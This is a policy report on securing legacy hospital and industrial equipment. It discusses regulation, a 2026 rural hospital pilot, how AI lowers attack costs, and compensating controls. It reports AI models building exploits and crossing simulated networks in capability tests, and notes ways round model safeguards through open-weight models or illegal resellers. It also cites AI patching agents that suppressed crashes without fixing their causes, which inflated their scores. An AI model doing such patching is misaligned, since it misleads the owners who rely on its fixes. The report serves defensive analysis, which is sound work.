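To fill some of this gap, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published guidance on legacy devices in April 2023. It defines them as devices that "cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats". Age does not matter under this definition, so a five-year-old monitor can be a legacy device, while a 15-year-old scanner that its maker still patches is not.

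The guidance divides a device's life into four stages. In the first, the maker develops the device, and in the second, the maker sells and fully supports it. In the third, limited support, the maker no longer sells the device and may be unable to patch all of it, for example because Microsoft has stopped updating the version of Windows it runs on. In the fourth, end of support, responsibility for security passes to the hospital. Makers should announce the dates of these changes well in advance and give hospitals the information they need to protect the device or plan its replacement.

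The FDA's guidance for new devices, completed in June 2025, similarly recommends that makers have a process for transferring the risk if a device stays in use after support ends, and that they explain this process to customers in advance.

Early notice helps a hospital that has money to spend. If it learns in 2027 that support for its monitors will end in 2031, it has four annual budgets in which to prepare. But the transfer of responsibility leaves the hospital in charge of a device it lacks the means to repair, so in practice it can only isolate the device, replace it or accept the danger. The guidance is also voluntary, so a maker can announce an early end to support without having to justify it to a regulator.

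Hospitals think device makers should do more. In 2018 the American Hospital Association (AHA) told a congressional inquiry into legacy devices that makers should be accountable for continuing to update and patch them. The AHA is warier of new duties for its own members. According to its *Administration officials discuss cybersecurity threats affecting hospitals, health care sector* (2024), it opposes mandatory requirements that come with too little funding and excessively harsh penalties for hospitals, and wants the government to address the whole healthcare sector. It also warns that some hospitals may lack the resources to maintain defences that keep changing.

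The AHA supports the federal government's cybersecurity goals for healthcare, which it helped develop. The goals include keeping a list of equipment and patching promptly. They were still voluntary in October 2026, according to *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a post by ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness. A hospital that adopted all of them would still need its scanner's maker to supply the patches.

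AdvaMed, the main association of US device makers, says that makers share responsibility for security with hospitals and others. Makers do not control how long Microsoft supports Windows, and some hospitals keep devices well beyond their planned lives. But makers chose the operating system, and they could have designed scanners so that a hospital could replace the computer without buying a whole new machine. A 2023 report that the FDA commissioned from the research organisation MITRE recommended research into such modular designs.

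Device makers and hospitals each prefer a rule under which the other pays more. Requiring makers to support devices for longer would probably raise the price of new ones, so hospitals would bear some of the cost too. But a maker can spread the cost of one patch over every hospital that owns the model, whereas each hospital has to isolate its own scanners. This is a good reason to keep makers responsible for longer where a patch is still technically possible.

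### The rural hospital pilot of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. It follows the Texas pilot for water utilities. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the project would defend hospital networks, supply physical backup devices after an attack so that care could continue, and "identify high-risk and legacy devices and replace them" (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*).

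Replacing old devices would go further than most federal help for hospitals, but the published accounts give little detail on how the pilot would do it. Technology companies are providing free services, but neither Starks nor Salivio (2026), in *White House backs cyber pilot to shield rural hospitals*, mentions a budget for new equipment, a number of devices to replace or a new legal duty for hospitals or device makers. None of the seven participating companies that Starks names, which include Microsoft and Cisco, makes scanners or pumps. One of them, Rilian, is supplying software that combines warnings from different security tools. This could help a hospital with few IT staff notice an intruder, but it would not fix the flaws in the hospital's devices.

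Officials see the project as a trial. It will evaluate technologies for use across the country, according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026). Salivio reports that Chris Klomp, a senior health department official, said the project could produce a model for every rural hospital. Six months may be enough to compare monitoring software or find forgotten devices, but it is a short time to choose, buy and install a scanner, especially for a hospital that has not budgeted for one.

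Earlier federal projects focused on research. In May 2024 the health research agency ARPA-H announced UPGRADE, a programme of more than $50 million to create tools that help hospital IT teams defend their systems. It aims to test patches on digital copies of hospital equipment, which could shorten one of the slowest steps in patching. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* describes another project it funded, CRASHCART, a mobile platform for hospitals under attack. Like the backup devices in South Carolina, CRASHCART could help a hospital keep treating patients while its own systems are down, whether the attackers used an unpatchable flaw or a stolen password.

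The South Carolina pilot is due to end in late April 2027. When it began, the White House had not said what would happen to the hospitals' free services after that.

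## What an attack costs and what AI has made cheaper

AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. In tests, the best models can also take over a simulated company network for a few hundred dollars or less. The evidence of savings is weaker for industrial controllers, and in an experiment from September 2026 an expert might have done better without AI. There is very little evidence on what AI saves an attacker who wants to damage a working plant, or one who fears arrest or retaliation.

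### The parts of the cost

Exploitation cost is the money, time, skill and access an attacker needs to turn a flaw into an effect. It has six parts.

| Part of the cost | What the attacker has to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Locate a system worth attacking | Once per site |
| Finding a flaw | Discover a weakness in a product or protocol | Once per product |
| Building an exploit | Turn the weakness into something that works | Once per product, with changes for each model |
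| Gaining access | Reach the equipment over the internet, a private network or a radio link | Once per site |
| Producing a physical effect | Learn how the plant runs and make it do something harmful | Once per site |
| Accepting the risk of being caught | Hide, or be ready to face the consequences | Every attack |

Making one part of an attack cheaper lowers the total cost by at most that part's share, and the shares differ greatly between systems. A controller that uses basic Modbus obeys any sender, so an attacker who can reach it has no flaw to find and almost no exploit to build, and AI cannot save much on either step. The flaw in the unprotected brakes on US freight trains is also public, and the larger expense may be getting people within radio range of enough trains.

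### Finding a target

Attackers could easily find exposed controllers before AI. They have used public search engines for connected devices to look for Siemens controllers with outdated software or poor protection, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. AI might sort the search results faster.

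### Finding a flaw

The fall in cost is clearest in the case of a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. The security company Calif announced the flaw on 17 November 2026. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher working with a new OpenAI model spent one hour finding the flaw, two hours developing an exploit and less than $200 on the model.

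The $200 doesn't include the researcher's pay, and someone with less experience might not have known where to look or which results to believe. Calif's researchers say the best hacker is currently a "centaur", part human and part AI. One of them guessed this would last "maybe three months, maybe three years". The figures also describe a success, and an attacker would have to pay for an unknown number of searches that found nothing.

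Unlike most legacy equipment, Java still receives patches, and researchers can read its source code and test it on any computer. The finding matters to owners of old equipment mainly because specialised devices, like those in hospitals, often contain common software that no longer receives updates.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the price of finding a single flaw over time. The company, which sells automated security testing, asked seven publicly available models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. An early attempt failed after 25 hours and $350. By July 2026 a model could find the flaw for $43, and by September one could do it in 13 minutes for $4.24, a tenfold fall in price in about two months. However, Xint knew there was a flaw to find, and one flaw may not be typical.

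Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less dramatic result from a wider test. The company, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had two OpenAI models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 14% of attempts on the easy challenges, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63%. On the hard challenges, the older model succeeded in 17% of attempts and Astra in 39%. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

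An attacker also pays for failed attempts, so these rates affect the cost of a success. If each attempt costs the same and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed. That is about seven attempts at 14% and fewer than two at 63%, so the cost of a success would fall by a factor of 4.5. This estimate is rough because the two models may differ in price, and repeating an attempt does not help if a model can never solve that challenge. The difficulty grades are also imprecise, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

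The UK's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two later models exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the tasks would become almost six times longer each year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February figure refers to tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a fixed limit on computing. The tasks are narrow, such as working out what a piece of code does, so the trend is better evidence about finding flaws and building exploits than about whole attacks.

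Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates, is particularly relevant to old equipment, which often comes without readable source code. In one of the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that the institute said could take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reported.

AI has also found old flaws in specialised software, including the four in EPICS that had gone unnoticed for decades. It may be able to do the same in industrial controllers. When Forescout asked a model to locate a known flaw in a controller's closed firmware, the model pointed to a different weakness. Forescout's researchers thought it might be new and set it aside for later study, but they had not confirmed it when they published.

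### Building an exploit for a controller

Forescout's main experiment, reported in September 2026, tested the known flaw. The company already had a working exploit for one controller made by the German manufacturer WAGO, and its researchers wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to make it work on a similar controller. They gave Claude the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's firmware and access to a physical unit.

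Claude confirmed the flaw by making the controller crash, although one session produced an exploit that didn't work. Getting the controller to run an attacker's code was much harder. Claude followed false leads and ran out of working memory several times. The researchers switched to a more capable version, showed it where the flaw was and helped it interpret parts of the firmware. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

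The final stage cost $535.74 in AI fees and took 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days. After solving the main problem, Claude took only 12 minutes to produce two working demonstrations, both of which made the controller send a signal over the network. The researchers then tried to turn the exploit into a tool for operating the controller remotely. One of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller.

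The $535.74 leaves out the earlier sessions, the ruined controller, the researcher's pay and the work that went into the original exploit. If the researcher's time cost $100 an hour and the session needed constant attention, the researcher's pay would add about $850, more than the AI cost. Forescout concedes that the same person could perhaps have adapted the exploit without AI in less time, for less money and without destroying the device.

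The experiment shows that a general-purpose model could do a large share of a job that few people can do, on a closed device where it had no source code and few ways to see what had gone wrong. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so we cannot tell whether AI saved anything, or how much. Any saving may be greater for an attacker who knows less than Forescout's researchers, but only up to a point, because Claude got stuck where it needed an expert.

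The result may also soon be out of date. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but it names more capable models that were already finding many flaws. Repeating the work with those models could take less help and money.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who only wants to interrupt a pump might just need to crash its controller, which Claude did relatively early. Changing how the pump runs without the operators noticing requires reliable control of the device, and Claude failed when it tried to get closer to that. An attacker with no spare controller would have to practise on the target, where a mistake like Claude's would reveal the attempt.

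Forescout's researchers had direct access to the controller in a test environment, so their result doesn't include the cost of getting into a plant or of using a compromised controller to cause physical harm.

### What attackers have done with AI

Criminals and spies also use AI to write exploits. According to Forescout, Google reported in May 2026 what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The five US agencies' warning about Siemens controllers followed in August. It is more relevant to legacy systems because the targeted products include old industrial equipment such as the S7-300, which dates from about 1994.

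NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into these controllers and disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers got in through default or weak passwords, then read and changed data on the devices. They mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The agencies inferred that the attackers were probably exploring the plants and testing their methods in order to cause disruption later. The advisory also lists safety incidents, damaged equipment and failures that spread to other businesses as things that could happen if attackers got into a controller, but it describes no case in which this campaign caused them.

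According to the agencies, AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They give no figures for either reduction, name no group and don't say how many plants were affected. The claim is plausible, since the attackers combined published information about the controllers with freely available code, and AI models are good at that kind of programming. But where free code already provides much of what an attacker needs, a competent programmer could have written a similar script without AI, so AI would mostly help people who cannot program well.

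Siemens was less alarmed. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026), the company said that the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and that attackers were using new techniques against possible configuration errors Siemens had described in July. The company had seen no increase in attacks on its industrial products. Jon Braley, who follows threats for industry groups in IT and in food and agriculture, had not heard from their members of any specific attacks.

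These statements don't necessarily contradict the advisory. Attackers exploring a plant have no reason to reveal themselves, and an owner who doesn't know that a controller is online is unlikely to notice an intruder. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI against old controllers, but not of how much money or time it saves them. It also covers many weaknesses that owners could remove with a patch or a password.

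### Gaining access

Plants often keep their controllers behind an office network, and the attackers who cut off heating in Lviv appear to have spent months inside the heating company's network first. The AI Security Institute's tests measure how well a model can cross such a network. Constantin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed in the hardest test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

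The institute says the models did original research, forming theories about the network and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier tests. It spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for longer. No human team attacked the network under the same conditions, and the five months don't indicate how long a human attacker would have needed. The test therefore shows that an attack by the models is cheap, but not how much cheaper it is than one by people. The comparison between the two Astra models is firmer, with the median cost falling by 61%.

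A setup error made the task easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would be. The $168 is therefore mainly the price of moving around inside a network. The institute plans to test separately how well models can break in from outside.

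The simulated company had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had less to search but also fewer ways in, since they could not trick an employee into revealing a password. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

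According to Thesis9, the safeguards were off during the test, but OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones and extra vetting for customers who want broader help with security work. An attacker would have to get around these protections or use another model.

The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap. If the older gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, a downloadable equivalent would appear between about May and September 2027. It could take longer, because the institute warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent advances.

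According to Martin, the NCSC said attacks were getting cheaper largely because of ready-made hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models without the developer's permission. The agency also said the frameworks' tools gave typical attackers only capabilities they could already get.

In the summer of 2026, AI models made by four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gained access to real systems while undergoing security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. AI made these entries faster and more numerous, but they depended on mistakes by the systems' owners.

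Some kinds of access, such as a connection to the SS7 network or a transmitter near a railway line, still depend on people or contracts. No published test measures whether AI makes either kind of access cheaper, and there is no strong reason to expect a large saving.

### Producing a physical effect

To cause harm through a controller, an attacker has to take it over and also know what it operates, what the normal settings are and what the plant will do when they change. Two water companies may use identical controllers for different jobs, so attackers have to gather much of this knowledge again at each site.

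The AI Security Institute has one simulated attack on an industrial control system, a seven-step test called Cooling Tower. No model had completed it when the institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both failed in the office network, before reaching the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Their failures therefore don't show whether they could handle industrial equipment.

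A later version of Mythos completed a simulated industrial attack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The seven failures used only time and computing, but at a real plant any of them might have triggered an alarm or stopped a machine. The operators could then have disconnected the network, so a real attacker may get only one attempt and would be much less likely to succeed than a model allowed ten.

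The simulation also includes only the equipment and behaviour that its designers put in. Real plants have mechanical safety valves, worn parts, undocumented repairs and staff who can run pumps by hand. Some also have reserves, like Braham's water tower. These protections make attacks much harder, and software tests tend to leave them out.

Simple disruption, like that in the July 2026 water attacks, was already easy. Serious and precise damage is harder to cause. In earlier research, Forescout adapted an exploit for the WAGO flaw to show how an intruder might defeat a drawbridge's safety controls. That took substantial expertise and effort, and the company advised most owners not to rank such attacks among their top concerns.

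Forescout now thinks owners should reconsider, because AI may reduce the expertise required. This forecast is reasonable, since AI models can read manuals and control programs quickly, and the attackers in the Siemens campaign were already reading data from controllers to understand how the plants worked. But nobody has measured how much less effort a damaging attack on a real plant now takes, and a responsible experiment would be hard to design. Claude's destruction of the WAGO controller is a small example of what can go wrong in one.

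### The risk of being caught

An attacker who might go to prison, or a government that might face retaliation, weighs that risk before attacking. The risk depends on how likely someone is to identify the attacker and how bad the consequences would be. AI could change the likelihood of identification, but public tests provide little evidence about this. The AI Security Institute has noted that its simulated networks lack active defenders and do not penalise models for setting off alerts, so an attack that triggers many alerts can score as well as one that triggers none.

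AI may help attackers hide, as the scripts in the Siemens campaign were supposed to do, but it may also expose them. Forescout expects AI-generated exploits to cause crashes and odd behaviour that defenders can detect. Attackers who use a commercial model also leave records with the company that runs it, which they can avoid by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

The consequences an attacker faces depend much more on police, courts and governments than on software. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A government that has not attacked a power station for fear of retaliation still has that reason to hold back when the exploit costs $200. Cheaper exploits matter more for people who were willing to take the risk but lacked the skill.

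### Which attacks benefit most

Suppose an exploit for one model of controller costs $10,000 to build, and gaining access to each site and learning how the plant runs costs another $2,000. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $500, the cost of attacking a single site falls by 79%, from $12,000 to $2,500. An attacker with 100 sites to hit was already spreading the $10,000 across all of them, so the cost per site falls by less than 5%, from $2,100 to $2,005.

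The amounts are invented, but the difference between the two attackers would hold for many realistic figures. Cheaper exploits matter most for equipment that few sites use, because attacking it was seldom worth the expense before. Obscurity has given old controllers from small manufacturers some protection, which AI is likely to weaken. Forescout suggests that AI could also lower the cost of adapting one exploit to many related devices at once, though its own experiment took more than eight hours of expert-guided work on a single device.

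So far, AI has clearly made it easier to find flaws and build exploits for common software, and the advisory on Siemens controllers suggests that simple attack scripts for industrial equipment have become easier to write too. Adapting a difficult exploit to a controller still took an expert, at least with the models Forescout used. Of the work attackers must do at each site, only moving through an office network has clearly become easier. Finding exposed equipment was already easy, and access to radio and signalling networks shows little change. AI's effect on how hard it is to cause physical damage, and on the risk of punishment, remains largely unmeasured.

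## Protecting equipment that cannot be repaired

An owner who cannot remove a flaw can still use compensating controls, which make it harder for an attacker to reach the equipment or do damage through it. For example, if a boiler controller obeys commands from any sender, the owner can put a firewall in front of it that lets through commands from only one computer.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies from six other countries, sets out the main controls for obsolete equipment. It advises owners to treat these controls as temporary and to set a date for replacing the equipment. It also warns that maintaining the protections and specialised skills for an old product can divert money from modernisation.

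The owner can patch or replace a firewall without stopping the plant behind it. The NCSC therefore recommends spending on modern, easily replaced equipment at the edge of the network and never relying on an obsolete device for security.

### Taking equipment off the internet

Removing a device from the public internet keeps out strangers who would find it with a search engine. This would have prevented most of the July 2026 attacks on US water systems, because many of the controllers, Paganini reports, had no firewall or gateway in front of them. Staff can still connect remotely through a gateway that checks who they are. Removal does little against an intruder who is already inside the owner's network, as the attackers in Lviv were.

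The best measurement of this control comes from Censys's *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*. In October 2024 Censys, which sells internet scanning, found nearly 400 control screens for US water facilities online, all running the same company's software. Anyone with a browser could operate 40 of them and read the displays of another 264. The rest required a login. Censys expected utilities to ignore a warning from a stranger, so it gave the list to the EPA and the software's manufacturer. The EPA reported that 24% of the unprotected systems were secure nine days later, and 58% by mid-November. Censys's scans showed the number of unprotected systems falling from more than 300 to fewer than 20 by May 2025.

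That is far faster than the decline in exposed Rockwell controllers, whose number fell by 47% over about six years. A single manufacturer could help every owner of the control screens, and a federal agency had a list of places to contact. Progress may be slower where many contractors have installed different equipment. Censys measured exposure, not attacks, so its figures don't show how many intrusions owners prevented by closing these openings.

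Scanning a device's old internet address is not enough to confirm that it has stayed offline, because addresses change and the device may still be exposed at a new one. Censys allowed for this by searching for the software's digital certificate. CISA warned that routine scans may also miss unrecorded modems.

### Dividing the network and filtering traffic

An owner can also divide a network so that only named machines can reach a vulnerable device. In the NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate only with its own controller. An intruder who takes over an office laptop then cannot reach the sensor directly, but one who takes over a permitted machine still can. Lee points out in his article for Cisco that old industrial equipment suits this approach because it usually communicates with only a few systems, so the list of permitted connections is short.

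Experts differ on how to make the division. Lee recommends virtual networks, which use settings on shared equipment to keep groups of machines apart. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with CISA and other partners, calls such settings "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from the rest and accepts them only as an interim step. It prefers separate switches and cables, because an attacker who gains control of shared equipment may be able to change its settings. But it allows virtual networks among systems that need the same level of protection, which is closer to what Lee describes. Existing switches can usually create virtual networks, so a small water company could start with those and buy separate equipment later.

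Filtering protects a device from harmful messages that arrive over a permitted connection. A firewall with an intrusion prevention system compares incoming traffic with known attacks and blocks any matches. Lee calls this "virtual patching", but the name overstates the protection, because a new kind of attack may match nothing on the firewall's list. Filtering is also weaker when the harmful message is valid, as with Modbus commands and SS7 location requests. According to the NCSC, some firewalls can distinguish commands that read a value from those that change one. A billing computer could then read a meter but not alter anything.

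Cisco sells firewalls and network equipment, so it gains when owners follow Lee's advice. But the government agencies recommend much the same controls, and better firewall settings would have protected NHS trusts from WannaCry. WannaCry spread by a known route that a firewall could close, so the case is good evidence that filtering protects against widespread, familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it protects against an intruder who has studied one plant.

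### One-way links and isolation

A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A treatment plant could use one to send tank levels to head office, and no command could come back over that link. The hardware enforces the direction, so a wrong setting cannot reverse it. A diode does not suit a pumping station that staff must control remotely, and it does not block other ways in, such as a USB drive. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by blocking replies that the equipment expects.

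Complete physical isolation is the most effective protection, according to the same guidance, but it interrupts communication between systems and often means going back to manual work. The agency wants Australian operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping essential services running, but they don't have to stay disconnected all the time. In one fictional example, an electricity company first disconnects remote workers, then its office network, and finally other companies. Operators with widely scattered sites may be unable to isolate each one because they depend on a telephone company's lines. Under the guidance, they should encrypt that traffic with a separate device and treat the lines as hostile.

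Lee argues that isolation seldom lasts. Staff and contractors look for shortcuts, and a connection set up for a quick repair can become semi-permanent. People work around even data diodes when they find them inconvenient. Cisco benefits if owners conclude that isolation is not enough and buy firewalls as well, but the unrecorded modems in the July attacks support Lee's argument. The Australian agency, which has nothing to sell, adds that isolated systems miss patches and that staff have to carry data to them on removable drives. These drives can bring in malicious software, and the machine that checks them may also be out of date.

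A direct connection to the equipment can also bypass several controls at once. Suppose a firewall stops 90% of attacks and a divided network stops 90% of those that get past it, so only 1% succeed. If a contractor then plugs a modem directly into the controller, an attacker who finds the modem bypasses both. An owner may therefore gain more from searching for unrecorded connections than from adding a third control.

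Testing shows whether isolation works. The Australian guidance recommends disconnecting all vital systems together during a test, because testing one system alone may miss something it depends on, such as a login server in the office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA has begun pilot assessments of whether American operators can run in isolation. If CISA published the results, even without naming the operators, they would help show how many have a plan that works.

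### Noticing an attack and running by hand

Monitoring can shorten an attack, though it cannot keep an intruder out. Industrial equipment repeats the same exchanges every day, so an unfamiliar computer sending commands to a boiler controller should stand out more than odd traffic on a busy office network. The Lviv attackers spent months inside the heating company's network, which would have given anyone monitoring it a long time to find them. Monitoring is much less useful against someone who reaches an exposed controller and changes its password within minutes. It also depends on somebody reading the alerts and knowing what to do.

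When other protections fail, staff may still be able to run the plant by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the extent of the damage in the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and also on the controller's model and function. The agencies advise utilities that restore a backup, as Braham did, to check it for malicious changes first, because they could otherwise reinstall those changes.

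Manual operation has limits too. NPR reported that officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pumping station failed in the middle of the night. Staff ready to work by hand still have to notice a failure and get to the site. Some equipment has no manual mode. Nurses can take a patient's pulse when a monitor is down, but nobody can do a CT scan by hand, so a hospital needs a second scanner or an arrangement with another hospital.

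### What the controls cost and how they weaken

The price of these controls depends heavily on the site, but for most of them the main cost is ongoing work, which is harder for a small operator to fund than a single purchase.

| Control | Main cost to a small operator | How it weakens over time |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | A secure gateway, or more trips to the site | Someone connects a new modem |
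| Division of the network | A specialist's time, plus new switches for physical separation | Exceptions build up as staff add equipment |
| Filtering | A modern firewall and regular updates | The updates lapse, or the firewall itself becomes obsolete |
| One-way link | Special hardware and the loss of remote control | Staff add another connection for convenience |
| Monitoring | People to read alerts and respond at any hour | Staff turn off alerts for maintenance and forget to restore them |
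| Manual operation | Practice, and enough staff for a long disruption | Experienced operators retire and procedures go out of date |

The cheapest measures are therefore disconnecting equipment, changing default passwords and holding drills. Christopher Hills of BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that fixing default passwords takes discipline, not new technology. The EPA offers water systems free cybersecurity assessments, which could help a small town decide where to start. But the agency's grants of more than $9 million, which also cover protection against extreme weather, are for midsize and large systems.

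### What AI offers defenders

AI can help owners with the paperwork and analysis that these controls require. A model could compare a utility's purchase records, manuals and network logs to build a list of its equipment, but someone would still have to visit the sites to find devices missing from all three. In IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), advisers to the security research firm suggest using AI to rank known flaws by urgency, because a very small team has no time to rank them itself.

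AI is also making it faster to review firmware. Forescout, whose researchers adapted an exploit with Claude, has joined an Anthropic programme that gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions on this kind of research. The company expects to analyse embedded devices faster and said it had already begun finding new flaws with AI. An owner who learns of such a flaw can isolate the affected device before an attacker exploits it.

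The larger programmes aim to find and repair flaws in source code, so they help software makers most. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes a Gemini model that works with a tool called CodeMender to find flaws, and write and test fixes, in minutes instead of weeks. The programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others use.

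A manufacturer could use Fairwind to search the code of a controller it sold 15 years ago for flaws. A town that owns the controller would get much less from the program, because towns rarely have the source code. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also limits use of the restricted model to a partner's internal security staff and bars the partner from sharing its access. A town that relies on an outside contractor would therefore have nobody eligible to use the model. It may get more from the free security clinics that Google funds, which according to Flynn have helped more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities.

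Anthropic began a similar effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which matter for old equipment because many devices contain open-source components. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious.

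By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14%. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was something "fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism, explaining that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk and that many of the reports were recent. Both are good reasons for a low early count, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, so there was also a shortage of people to make repairs.

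In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare, and said it would put more effort into getting flaws fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company's model can also rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming mistakes. Rewriting a program this way could remove many flaws at once, including some that nobody has found. The new program would still have to fit on the old hardware and behave exactly as the plant requires, and it would need certification if it ran on safety equipment.

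Old code also makes it hard to tell whether an AI-written patch works. In PatchBench, a September 2026 test of 11 AI patching agents, the agents often stopped the crash that revealed a flaw but left its cause in place, according to Convective's *7 Things a Legacy System Needs Before an AI Agent Patches It*. Checking only for the crash inflated the agents' success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, so an agent that appeared to fix 55 flaws out of 100 might have fixed only about 30. Convective, which sells modernisation of old systems, recommends writing tests that record what the program does now, rehearsing how to undo a change, and having a named person approve each patch. These precautions make sense for a pump controller, where a faulty patch could stop the water.

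### When the owner cannot install a fix

Finding a flaw helps little when the owner cannot install a repair. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* makes this objection to Glasswing, noting that an industrial patch may require a planned outage "if it's possible at all". Nozomi sells industrial security products and was asking for firms like itself to be included. CX Today reports that it has since joined, as has its competitor Dragos, which promised to share what it learns about AI in industrial security (Lavender, in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*). Their expertise may improve the advice owners receive, but it cannot make an old controller accept new firmware.

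AI's usefulness for patching depends heavily on who controls the code. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own software. If a controller's maker has gone out of business, AI may still find a flaw in the firmware and even draft a repair, but a device that requires the maker's digital signature will reject the repair. AI review helps even less with Modbus or the train brakes, because their flaws are already public.

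The day after Fairwind's launch, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electricity companies and local governments. The money comes as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Utilities cannot spend it on new controllers. OpenAI says that teams it helped after the July attacks checked code and settings and developed fixes while the water systems kept running, but it does not say how many utilities benefited.

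Summer Craze Fowler, an adviser to IANS, argued that access to the best models would not help organisations without staff who know how to use them, and called for trained defenders. OpenAI partly agrees, and has started a training pilot for public bodies and water systems. Josh More, another IANS adviser, thinks that removing old systems, dividing networks and limiting users' privileges is more effective than learning another security technology. Those measures should probably come first for a utility with an exposed controller and one technician.

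Faster discovery also shortens the time owners have to prepare. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, if that is sooner. Both periods are short for a plant that patches once a year. If no patch is coming, the owner could use the 90 days to isolate the equipment, but only if the researcher or the maker warns them privately. Otherwise the owner learns of the flaw when it is published.

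## Laws on support periods and forced retirement

Security agencies advise owners to treat protections around old equipment as temporary, but owners can ignore this advice. Lawmakers have tried three kinds of binding rules. A support duty requires the manufacturer to supply patches for a set period. A risk duty requires the operator to manage the danger from its equipment in ways it can justify. A retirement duty requires the owner to remove equipment by a certain date.

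A single device shows how much these duties differ. Suppose a water utility bought a programmable logic controller in 2011 and has used it to run a pump ever since. The controller accepts basic Modbus commands from any sender, and its maker stopped writing patches in 2022. It connects to the control room through a cellular router of about the same age.

### The EU's minimum support period

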